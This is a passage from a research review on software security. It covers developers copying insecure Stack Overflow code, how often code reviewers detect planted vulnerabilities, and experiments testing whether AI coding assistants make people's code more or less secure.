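Finally, seven interviewees said that the flaw didn't matter in their project. One had written a cheating tool for a video game and used encryption only to give each subscriber an identifier, so he could see whether people were sharing subscriptions. He argued that nobody would gain anything by cracking it, and he may have been right, since even ECB is harmless in some programs. Bai and colleagues suspect that some of these answers were defensive, since everyone had thought encryption worth using.

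After hearing the explanation, 11 interviewees could describe how to fix the flaw. Many of these errors are easy to correct, so the hard part had been noticing them. But only two developers fixed the code. One deleted the project, one closed their GitHub account, and 11 changed nothing.

People's accounts of their own checking may be unreliable. In the survey, 36 of the 43 open-source developers who used security code from Stack Overflow said they check it for security. In the interviews, which concerned a specific project, only four of 12 had considered security. The questions differed, but the gap suggests that people describe what they think they should do. One interviewee called pasting code from forums "monkey behavior", typical of junior programmers, and later said of his own flawed code that he had "grabbed it from some forum".

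The study also had no control group. Everyone in it had the flaw in their project, so we can't tell from it how often the same habits protect other developers. These 19 people missed the flaw at least once despite reading the code to understand it, but doing so may have helped others avoid it, and the researchers had no reason to contact them.

### Do votes and reputation help?

Of the 104 people who explained how they judge forum code, 16 relied on other users, for example on votes, comments or the author's reputation. Seven compared several solutions to the same problem to see whether they agreed. Both strategies seem reasonable for someone who can't judge the code on their own.

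In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Chen, Fischer and colleagues tested how well such signals work. They collected answers with Java security code from 2008 to 2017, kept those whose code appeared more than once on the site, and labelled the code by hand. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones (45%). Among answers about TLS, 70% were insecure.

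| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (votes for minus votes against) | 5 | 14 |
| Average views | about 18,700 | about 36,500 |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Share that the person asking accepted | 38% | 37% |

Votes and views carry almost no information about an answer's security, so they don't reliably lead people to insecure answers. Insecure answers had higher average scores, and Chen and colleagues conclude that such answers attract more attention, but a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. When the researchers compared the rankings of all the answers instead, they found no significant difference in score (p = 0.97). Views did differ significantly, but the effect size was only 0.10. This is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure answer has more views than a randomly chosen secure one, minus the chance of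 the opposite. Without ties, the insecure answer would have more views 55% of the time.

Reputation is a slightly better guide to security. Among answers from "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, 34% were insecure, compared with 45% overall. Users can earn those points on any subject, so a high score may reflect good advice about screen layouts rather than security. One respected Android expert had posted nine insecure snippets, probably without noticing the flaws, as the researchers found no sign that the user knew about them or meant any harm.

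Choosing a snippet because several answers agree on it is no safer. Insecure snippets appeared in slightly larger groups of near-identical copies than secure ones, 3.8 against 3.0 on average. The largest insecure group had 32 copies of code that accepts any certificate. Of those answers, 25 had no warning, six had at least one comment about the problem, and one had a warning from its author against using the code in a real product.

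Even a security warning often does little to stop people from copying a snippet. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with a warning in the comments were in more apps than those without one, and that the empty TrustManager had such warnings too. This doesn't mean that warnings encourage copying, since popular snippets probably attract both more warnings and more copying.

Forum users sometimes correct insecure answers. In 2011, someone who wanted fast, simple encryption accepted an answer that used DES, an outdated cipher. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and in 2013 another user posted a secure alternative. Anyone who copied the accepted answer before the comments appeared would have seen no warning.

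### When copying helps

One experiment found the opposite of what the research on Android apps would suggest. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, asked 40 computer science students to build the registration page of a social network. The students had up to eight hours and could use the web. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy programming interfaces are to use.

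Only 12 of the 40 students met even a modest standard for protecting the passwords, which required just some kind of hash. All 12 were among the 17 who had copied password-storage code from websites. Nine of the 12 also scored six out of seven on a stricter scale, because they had found pages with strong, up-to-date methods.

The students chose whether to copy, however, so the experiment doesn't show that copying caused the better results. Of the 17 copiers, 14 had received the security instruction, and the three without it all failed. Among the 20 students with the instruction, 12 of the 14 copiers succeeded and none of the other six did. But six of these 20 students never tried to secure the passwords, which they blamed on technical problems with the rest of the task. Most likely, students who got as far as working on security looked for code to copy, and the code they found was good.

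The instruction had a very large effect. Of the 20 students who received it, 14 tried to store the passwords securely, compared with two of the 20 who didn't receive it. Neither of those two had any protection in the final version. Eight of the 20 without the instruction said they hadn't known that hashing and salting mattered for passwords. Two believed their passwords were secure, although they had done nothing to protect them.

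Naiakshina and colleagues accept the earlier evidence about insecure snippets, and both sets of results can be true. A student who looks for a way to store passwords securely finds pages that often compare several methods and explain the weak ones. No student who copied used the least secure example on a page. A developer with a certificate error wants to make it disappear, and an empty TrustManager does that. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason so many people voted for such code. Copying can help people who know they have a security problem, but it is riskier for those who think they have some other problem.

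Good sources didn't protect everyone. One student combined code from four websites, including a function that took a salt as an input. The example didn't show how to create the salt, so the student left it out, and the final program scored two out of seven.

Later work by Felix Fischer and others tried to bring safe snippets to people who aren't looking for security. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography* (2019), Fischer, Xiao and colleagues added nudges to the forum, prompts that steer readers towards stronger code but leave the choice to them. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (2021), Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags studied how Google ranks secure and insecure examples, and proposed reordering the results. Developers who click on the top result would then be more likely to get secure code, though they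 would be no better at detecting flaws.

### A forum answer and an assistant's reply

Stack Overflow answers are public, so if one reader spots a flaw and comments on it, later readers can see the comment. A flaw can therefore be caught even if most readers miss it. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of spotting the flaw and commenting, the chance that at least one of 1,000 readers would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. An AI assistant's reply usually has only one reader, so the chance would stay at 1%.

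The forum did much worse than this calculation suggests. Insecure answers about TLS averaged about 37,000 views, but 25 of the 32 in the largest group had no warning. This is weak evidence that few ordinary readers noticed the flaws, although those who did may have closed the page without commenting. Either way, the loss of public comments is less serious than it first appears.

People also use forum code and AI-written code differently. A forum snippet was written for somebody else's program, so the developer often has to rename things, supply a key or connect it to other code. Of the 104 people who explained how they judge forum code, 17 said they rarely or never use it directly, and some described rewriting all of it. Adapting code gives people a reason to read it, though they can also introduce mistakes, like the student who left out the salt. An assistant can return code that already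 fits the user's program, and the user can accept it without reading it.

A forum page may also show several answers, with arguments about which is better. This probably helped the students see that some methods were weaker than others. An assistant normally gives one solution. The user can ask for alternatives, or ask whether the code is secure, and get a reply within seconds. But the user has to think to ask, and only two of the 20 students given no security instruction tried to protect the passwords.

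When someone repairs a forum answer, later visitors get the better version, but existing copies stay as they are. A company that improves its assistant can help everyone who asks from then on, across many kinds of code at once, but this doesn't fix code that people have already accepted. AI-written code is also harder to trace. Researchers could follow forum snippets into apps because thousands of developers had pasted nearly the same lines. An assistant can write the same flaw differently for each user, which is why Schreiber and Tippe had to rely on comments that credited an AI tool.

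Most of the reasons that copiers gave can also apply to code from an AI assistant. A developer may care only whether the code works, be unable to judge its security, or believe that nobody will attack the program. The wish for somebody else to handle security may even be stronger with an assistant. No interviewee thought of a stranger on Stack Overflow as their security reviewer, but an assistant that confidently answers questions about encryption could easily seem like one, even though it wrote the code.

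## How often do reviewers find a flaw that is there?

To measure detection, researchers put a known vulnerability into a piece of code, ask programmers to review it, and check whether their comments identify it. When nobody had mentioned security, between 3% and 65% of reviewers found the flaw, depending mostly on the flaw. Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised the rate a lot, but 39% still missed one common flaw and 54% missed another. Nearly all of these reviewers could program, and most did so for a living, so people who can't read code would presumably do worse.

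### Seven flaws in one application

In an early experiment in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were cases of SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery (in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site). None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not reliably better at finding them.

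Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between reviewers may therefore come from how readily they report flaws rather than how well they can tell secure code from insecure code. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) says Edmundson and colleagues concluded that several people may have to inspect the same code to find a vulnerability, which can make manual review too expensive to be practical.

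### A familiar attack and an unfamiliar one

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers find a flaw more easily when they recognise the attack. The study recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. The instructions described the study as research on improving code review and did not mention security.

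Both versions of the code used something the user typed without checking it. One put an employee's ID straight into a database query, a textbook SQL injection flaw. The other let employees buy extra vacation days without checking that the number was positive. The program multiplied that number by a price, so an employee who "bought" minus five days received money instead of paying. Both versions worked normally for honest employees, and a reviewer could see everything needed to spot either flaw.

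Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) noticed that the program accepted negative numbers. (The paper's text gives 18%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Braz and colleagues describe the first flaw as seven times more likely to be found, but this is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities:

(52/28) / (14/52) ≈ 6.9

In terms of probability, reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection.

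Both versions also had an ordinary bug, which 49% of the SQL injection group and 56% of the vacation purchase group found. This suggests that the vacation purchase group was not simply less careful. The SQL injection group found the vulnerability more often than the bug, while the vacation purchase group found the bug more than twice as often as the vulnerability.

Reviewers who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who caught the flaw involving negative vacation days were more likely to say a habit had helped, such as always checking what a user can enter. This flaw doesn't match a well-known attack, so they had to work out how someone might abuse the code.

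Reviewers recognised SQL injection best, but current models already avoid that flaw in most of Veracode's tests, so being able to spot it is less useful for reviewing AI-written code.

### Asking for a security review

In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022, *Less is More*) tested whether asking reviewers to look for security problems helps. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered new users of a website. The researchers told them to assume the code compiled and passed all its tests.

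The code had two vulnerabilities. It hashed passwords with MD5, like the first example in this report. It also wrote failed database queries to a log file along with the user's personal details, which anyone with access to the log could read.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group received no instructions about security. The researchers gave the other three a definition of a vulnerability and asked them to look for security problems. Two of those three groups also had to work through a checklist.

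| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the MD5 hash | Found the log leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| A security request | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| The request and a 7-item checklist | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

The paper prints 61% for MD5 in the last row, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

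Of the 33 people who were not asked to look for security problems, only one found the log leak, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. With a group this small, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 16%.

Braz and colleagues report that the security request made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is again a ratio of odds. The probability of finding at least one of the two flaws about tripled, from 24% (8 of 33 people) without the request to 72% (84 of 117) with it. Reviewers had to find both flaws to make the code secure, and only 43 of the 117 with the request (37%) did so, compared with none of the 33 without it.

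The checklists made no significant difference. The researchers cut a 78-item list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, to 22 items. The seven-item version contained only items relevant to this code, which is more help than a real reviewer could normally expect. But the groups were small, and for MD5 the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 28-point gain from the short checklist.

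Reviewers' comments suggest one reason the checklists didn't help more. A checklist can remind people to ask whether a hash function is strong, but they still have to know the answer. One reviewer with a checklist considered MD5 and judged it "a good choice". Another looked up its strength on Google. Two security engineers who tested the materials found both flaws before reading the checklist, so the code contained enough information for someone with the right training to find them.

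### Not looking and not seeing

A reviewer can miss a flaw because they weren't looking for security problems, or because they looked and didn't recognise it. A reminder to look for them can help in the first case but not in the second.

A later stage of the 2021 experiment helps to separate the two. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and asked those who had missed it to look again. On this second look, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. The other 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw in their code.

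The next table combines this result with those from the 2022 experiment. For the first two flaws, the middle column shows the share of people who found the flaw on their second look. For the other two, it shows how much higher the detection rate was in the group given a plain security request than in the group without one.

| Flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Added by a warning or request | Still missed |
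|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Negative number of days | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Passwords hashed with MD5 | 21% | 40% | 39% |
| Personal details in the log | 3% | 43% | 54% |

About half of the people who missed the MD5 flaw or the log leak in an ordinary review would have found it if asked to think about security. Most people who missed the negative number did so even though they knew the code had a vulnerability.

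People in the 2021 experiment had both a warning and more time for their second look, and no group looked again without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Three people said they had already noticed the SQL injection the first time, and the warning only made them confident enough to report it.

Some of the people who missed a flaw may not have looked very hard. Among those who never found the negative-number flaw, ten blamed a lack of attention and nine said they had focused on other aspects of the code, while only six blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Eight had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so they had no reason to keep searching. People also find it easier to admit they were distracted than to admit they didn't know something, so these explanations may understate how much knowledge matters.

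In ordinary work, many reviewers probably don't look for security problems. Braz and Bacchelli surveyed 182 people with code review experience and first asked what kinds of problems they look for. Only nine mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where it mattered. After security came up in the survey, 111 said they always consider it. Developers who copied code from forums showed a similar gap between what they said they did and what they had done on a particular project.

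Some reviewers assume that security is somebody else's job. In the 2022 experiment, three people who hadn't been asked to look for security problems said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility. One expected "some separate security assessment". Braz and Bacchelli also found in their survey that reviewers sometimes disregard security because of what they assume about how the rest of the application works.

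### Finding a flaw and rejecting the code

A reviewer who approves flawed code may still have noticed the flaw. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelance developers to review code that stored passwords insecurely and to say whether they would release it. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that the study had 44 participants and that each saw one working snippet. Half of the freelancers received a prompt about security.

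Almost half of the 44 freelancers wanted to release the code. The others may not have found the flaw, since they could have rejected the code for being untidy or slow. Some of those who approved it may have noticed the flaw and thought it acceptable. The freelancers said they felt responsible for security, but they didn't focus on it in their reviews. The prompt had a significant effect on their awareness of security, which fits the 2022 experiment with MD5.

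### Reviewers who can run the code

The reviewers in these experiments had to read the code, but someone who gets code from an assistant can usually run it as well. *Write, Read, or Fix?* (Fulton, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations. Freelance and student Python programmers received code that encrypted data and stored encryption keys. It contained six ordinary bugs and five security flaws. None of the security flaws made a test fail.

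Thirty-seven people had to read the code and comment on any bugs or vulnerabilities. They could see the tests but couldn't run them. Another 40 had to find and fix the problems, and could run the code and the tests as often as they liked.

Readers found 64% of the ordinary bugs and 41% of the security flaws, while fixers found 71% of the bugs but only 12% of the security flaws.

| Security flaw | Readers who found it (of 37) | Fixers who found it (of 40) |
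|---|---|---|
| The same starting value for every encryption | 18 (49%) | 10 (25%) |
| The same salt every time | 17 (46%) | 4 (10%) |
| A weak method of turning a password into a key | 17 (46%) | 3 (8%) |
| Too few rounds of that method | 12 (32%) | 4 (10%) |
| ECB mode | 11 (30%) | 3 (8%) |

All 40 fixers began by running the code, and 31 moved on as soon as it ran successfully. The tests helped them find the bugs that made tests fail, but once the tests passed, the fixers seem to have believed they had finished. Readers had no test results to rely on, so they examined the whole program more evenly.

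The true difference may be smaller than the study found. Commenting on a flaw takes less effort than repairing it, so some fixers may have noticed a problem and left it alone. The researchers also offered a $5 bonus for finding most of the ordinary bugs but nothing for security flaws. That gave both groups a reason to concentrate on making the code work, although many people who use an AI assistant have the same priority.

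The readers achieved their better result with few false alarms. As a group, they made 75 correct reports of security flaws and eight reports of vulnerabilities that the researchers had not planted and did not count as real. Fixers made one such report. Some of the readers' eight were reasonable concerns outside the task. Two readers complained that the encryption had no starting value but missed the real problem, its use of ECB, a mode that doesn't take one.

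These eight reports are the closest thing to a false alarm rate in the recent experiments. Fulton and colleagues didn't show anyone a secure version of the code, and neither did Braz and colleagues in either experiment, so we don't know how often the same reviewers would have objected to secure code. But guessing can't explain much of the detection in these studies, because reviewers had to identify the actual flaw, not just call the code insecure.

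Finding a flaw didn't always lead to a correct repair. Readers proposed a change that would have worked for 61 of the 75 flaws they found. Fixers repaired 12 of the 24 they found.

### Which reviewers do better?

After accounting for other differences between reviewers, Braz and colleagues found that years of professional experience did not significantly predict who caught the flaw in either of their experiments. This agrees with what Edmundson and colleagues found in 2013. Developers can write software for many years without learning that MD5 is a bad way to store passwords.

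Habits and security knowledge were better predictors. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often and those who said they thought about vulnerabilities while programming were more likely to find the flaw in their first review. Among participants shown the SQL injection, those who found it were also more likely to be familiar with vulnerabilities, to have taken security courses and to keep their knowledge up to date. In the 2022 experiment, thinking about vulnerabilities while programming predicted whether people found the log leak, but not whether they found the use of MD5. People who spent longer on the review were also more likely to find the log leak.

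Reviewers described their own habits after the review, and in the 2022 experiment they had already seen the answers. Someone who has just found a vulnerability may overstate how often they think about security, so the true effect of these habits could be smaller. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

### When reviewers know that AI wrote the code

In the experiments above, people wrote the code, or at least nobody told the reviewers that it came from an AI. Reviewers might trust AI-written code more or less than code written by a person. Three studies from 2026 look at this question, but they were designed to measure reviewers' attention and judgement, not whether reviewers could find a planted security flaw.

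*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to follow developers as they reviewed code labeled as written by an AI model. They spent more time on such code but did not examine it more thoroughly. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant rated four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the label said the author had used AI and whether it gave them a junior or senior job title. The job title biased the ratings, but the AI label did not.

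*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) examines what evidence reviewers want before they approve an AI-written change, and notes that little research has looked at how these decisions differ from those about human-written changes.

If an AI label has little effect on how carefully people read, the detection rates from the older experiments should be a reasonable guide for similar flaws in AI-written code. This is an assumption, since nobody in these three studies had to find the same vulnerability with and without the label. AI models also make a different mix of mistakes from people, and the mix matters a lot because detection rates range from 3% to 65%.

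### Would a real team do better?

The participants in these experiments had some disadvantages that a real team wouldn't have. They didn't know the code, reviewed it only once, and faced no consequences for missing a flaw. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, the reward was a $5 donation to charity, and the 2021 paper notes that people pay more attention when the stakes are higher. A real team also knows what its data are for, which helps it judge a choice like ECB.

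Real projects can also use more than one reviewer. Braz and colleagues found that reviewers who weren't asked to consider security had a 21% chance of noticing MD5. If each reviewer's chance were independent, a project would need ten such reviewers for a 90% chance that at least one would notice, or three if they were asked to consider security. In practice it would need more, because colleagues often have similar training and so similar gaps in their knowledge.

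The experimental task was also easier than real work because the code was short and self-contained, while real changes can be much larger and harder to follow. The researchers excluded people who made little effort, but careless reviewers at work can still approve code. In the 2021 experiment, 194 people went past the welcome page but only 146 counted as valid participants, partly because the researchers removed anyone who skipped or skimmed the review.

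People who know they are in a study may also behave better than usual. The best evidence on this comes from writing code, not reviewing it. Naiakshina and colleagues hired freelancers through a front company to build a system that stored passwords, so the freelancers thought it was a normal job. The group later repeated the experiment but told participants it was research, and found no significant difference in how securely people stored the passwords.

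The repeat, *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020), also showed how much the instructions mattered. Of the 22 freelancers who were asked for secure storage, 15 submitted a secure solution, compared with five of the 21 who weren't asked. The groups were so small that comparing the two experiments could have missed a moderate effect of knowing about the research. In a further study, developers employed by companies chose more secure methods than students or freelancers did, but their choices still depended on whether the instructions mentioned security. Professional teams may therefore detect more flaws than these experiments suggest, but still miss some they would have found if asked to look for them.

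Records from real projects can't show what share of security flaws reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many were in the code they read. Braz and colleagues (2021) cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. Reviewers may have overlooked many flaws, or there may have been few to find. Braz and colleagues also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects, which concluded that code review reduces the number of security bugs.

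## Does working with an assistant change how secure people's code is?

The reviewers in the previous section judged finished code. Someone who works with an assistant also decides what to ask for, keep and rewrite, so the final program can be more or less secure than what they would have written alone. Experiments that gave only some programmers an assistant have produced conflicting main findings. The best-known one found that the assistant made code less secure, while later ones found no clear difference or hints of a benefit. Most of the groups were small, and the studies looked for different flaws. Asking people for secure code had a much larger effect on security than telling them to use an assistant.

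### An early warning

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people up to two hours to complete several short programming tasks. They randomly gave 33 of them access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without it. All the participants could search the web and knew that the tasks had to do with security. Two-thirds were undergraduates.

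| Task | Language | Fully secure with Codex | Fully secure without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

On the encryption task, 17 of the 33 people with Codex submitted a plainly insecure solution, such as a simple substitution cipher, compared with 2 of the 14 without it. On the folder task, Codex's code often checked only that a file's path began with the name of the permitted folder. A path such as /safedir/../private passes that check but leads outside the folder.

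One participant received message-signing code that lacked an import statement, so the program stopped with an error. The participant fixed the error, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code, which worked but was insecure.

On every task, the people with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the people without it. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with Codex and 2.0 without, though the 2.0 comes from only two people.

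Perry and colleagues call the drop in security significant in their abstract, but their regression gives weaker evidence for it. After allowing for security courses, student status and years of programming, they found an overall effect with a p-value of 0.056. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. No single task passed the stricter threshold they used to account for running several tests.

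Some of the results for single tasks depend on very few people. In the signing task, one of 33 answers was secure in one group and three of 14 in the other. For the database task, the paper's text gives 7% as the share of people without Codex who wrote code open to SQL injection, but its results table gives 21%. The reported p-value of 0.041 fits only the 7% figure. With 21%, the p-value would be about 0.3, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

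### Two experiments in C

Programmers who use the language C manage the computer's memory themselves, and a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite it. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half of the students received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. The students' instructions were to produce as much working functionality as possible. Three researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading every submission together.

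The paper's best-known result is that the students with Codex produced severe bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The 10% is a limit that the researchers chose in advance, not a difference they measured. They used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not too much worse. It starts from the assumption that the assisted group is worse by more than the limit:

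μ(assisted) > 1.10 × μ(control)

Here μ is the average number of severe bugs per line of code. If the data make an increase in μ of 10% or more unlikely, researchers conclude that any increase is smaller than that. The data supported this conclusion for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a program (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to support it for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

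The measured differences were small, and their direction depended on whether bugs were counted per line or per function. Students with Codex had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line, but slightly more per function that compiled (2.21 against 2.09). Neither unit is ideal. For example, extra harmless lines lower the per-line rate without removing a bug.

The assisted students also finished more functions. The 204 that compiled contained 451 severe bugs, while the control group's 139 contained 290. The assisted group had 56% more bugs almost entirely because more of its functions compiled. The control group would presumably have added more bugs if it had finished the rest.

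In a later blog post, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) pointed out that people write so many bugs in C, with or without help, that a difference between the groups can be hard to detect. Code that is no worse than the control group's can also still be unsafe, and Sandoval thought the answer could be different for code that runs on a web server.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) also used C, but had each of 25 people, nearly all students, solve one problem with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The researchers told everyone to write secure code. The easier problem was a sign-in function, and the harder one was code to carry out transactions listed in a file. A solution's score was 100 minus the percentage of possible vulnerabilities it contained.

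On the easier problem, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without, a gap of one and a half flaws out of 12. The means differed by less than one flaw. Mousavi and colleagues summarise this study as showing better security on complex tasks, but only 18 people had a valid solution to the harder problem, and a gap of that size would appear by chance in about a third of such experiments (p = 0.36).

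Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with a hard problem stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any solution, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. This is plausible, but they had too few participants to test it.

### A larger trial with web flaws

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited a much larger group of 159 developers, mostly freelancers. The developers built part of a website in Python where users register, log in and keep a list of links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told all of them to pay attention to security.

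The researchers looked for five flaws and gave one point for each flaw a developer avoided. Among the 138 working solutions, the average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
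| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Unchecked user input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini users stored passwords insecurely about half as often as people without AI (17 of 91, against 19 of 47). Jost and colleagues did not test this flaw separately. A gap this large would appear by chance in roughly one experiment in a hundred, but it is the largest of five gaps, which makes a chance result more likely. The assistant made practically no difference for cross-site request forgery, a flaw that almost everyone left in their code.

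The total score therefore combines what looks like a real improvement on some flaws with almost no change on others. It also doesn't show that the groups were equal. Based on the published averages, a rough 95% interval for the advantage of paid Gemini over no AI runs from about zero to 0.9 fewer flaws out of five. The data are consistent with no benefit, but not with much harm.

More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code. In the results table, the odds of avoiding a flaw rose by 23% for each standard deviation of programming experience (about five years), though the text also gives 43%. In the code review experiments, years of experience did not significantly predict who found a flaw. Writing secure code and noticing someone else's mistake may be different skills, or the review experiments may have been too small to show a modest effect. Developers who reported security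 experience scored slightly lower than the rest (1.95 against 2.20), but this difference could be due to chance.

In a study of 44 professionals, Mousavi and colleagues similarly found that Copilot helped participants produce more working code but did not significantly improve its security.

### What happens when someone asks for security

Most people who use an assistant at work don't get a reminder about security with each task. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, tested the effects of such a reminder and of an instruction to use AI separately. In early 2024, they hired 80 freelancers to write the registration code for a university social network in Java, and randomly gave each person one of four sets of instructions. Those not told to use AI could still use an assistant.

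The researchers scored password storage from 0 to 7, with points for features such as a salt and a slow hash. A score of 6 met what they considered the industry standard. They then asked anyone who had stored readable passwords to store them securely, and scored the final version too.

| Instructions | Average first score | First version scored 6 or more | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.3 | 4 of 20 | 5.2 |
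| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 0 of 20 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 10 of 20 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 9 of 20 | 3.9 |

The security instruction significantly raised the first score, whether or not it came with the instruction to use AI. Average scores were lower with the AI instruction, but not significantly.

Judging by their final scores, many people could have protected the passwords from the start. In the group with neither instruction, 15 of the 20 people first stored readable passwords, but after the follow-up request this group had the best average score of the four groups. Six people across all groups declined to change their code. Several of them believed that Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, already protected the passwords.

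Yardim and colleagues also conclude that AI helps when people are told both to use it and to write secure code. In the group given both instructions, the 13 people who reported using an assistant averaged 4.6 on their first version, while the seven who reported not using one averaged 0.9. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, so they may have been less careful in general. In the group given only the security instruction, where using AI was optional, the averages were much closer, at 4.2 for the 11 who used it and 3.7 for the nine who didn't.

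#### The same task before AI assistants

Naiakshina and colleagues gave freelancers the same task before AI assistants became popular. The newer paper's comparison with that study is ambiguously worded, but on either reading the earlier freelancers averaged less than 1 without a security instruction and about 2 with one. The new averages of 1.3 and 4.0 are clearly higher, and Yardim and colleagues attribute the increase to the assistants.

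Their individual results don't support this very well. Of the four people who stored passwords well without being given either instruction, three reported using no AI. Among people given the security instruction, even those who used no AI averaged 3.7, nearly twice the earlier figure. The two studies also recruited through different platforms several years apart, and general knowledge of password storage may have improved between them.

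In 2023, the researchers also ran the task in a laboratory with 21 computer science students. About a third of them protected the passwords, the same share as in the comparable group from before AI assistants. Telling students to use AI had a much clearer effect on whether their code worked. Seven of the ten students who were told to use it produced working code, compared with one of the other 11.

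#### How a request changes the answer

Screen recordings from the laboratory show how the wording of a request can affect the code ChatGPT writes. ChatGPT told one student, who had both instructions, to use bcrypt, the slow password hash, with a salt. The student couldn't install the bcrypt library, told ChatGPT so and asked how else to hash a password. ChatGPT replied with code that used SHA-256, a fast hash, without a salt. The student pasted it and scored 2. Another student also wanted to avoid outside libraries but had asked for a random salt, received code with one and scored 5.

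A third student was told to use AI but given no other instructions. ChatGPT mentioned bcrypt in the middle of a reply about making the code work, and the student adopted every suggestion in the reply except bcrypt. Good advice from an assistant doesn't help much if the user sees security as outside the task.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, describes how assistants also tend to leave security incomplete unless someone asks for it.

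### Why the results conflict

| Study | People | Assistant | Work | What they heard about security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 33 with AI, 14 without | Codex | Short tasks in three languages | The tasks were security-related |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 29 with AI, 29 without | Smaller Codex model | Shopping list in C | Instructions stressed working functions |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, each with and without AI | Copilot | Two problems in C | Write secure code |
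| Jost and colleagues | 106 with AI, 53 without | Gemini | Website in Python | Pay attention to security |
| Yardim and colleagues | 80 freelancers in four groups | Any, mostly ChatGPT | Password storage in Java | Half were asked for secure storage |

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, blame inconsistent methods for many of the disagreements in this field. They argue that a fair comparison needs identical instructions and conditions, and that researchers should judge security only in code that works. The results table from Perry and colleagues does not meet the last requirement. It counts four answers to the folder task from people with Codex as secure, but two of them did not open files correctly.

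Counting only working code can also distort a comparison. If an assistant helps weaker programmers finish, their code is counted only in the assisted group. The assistant could then appear to lower security even if it made nobody's code less secure.

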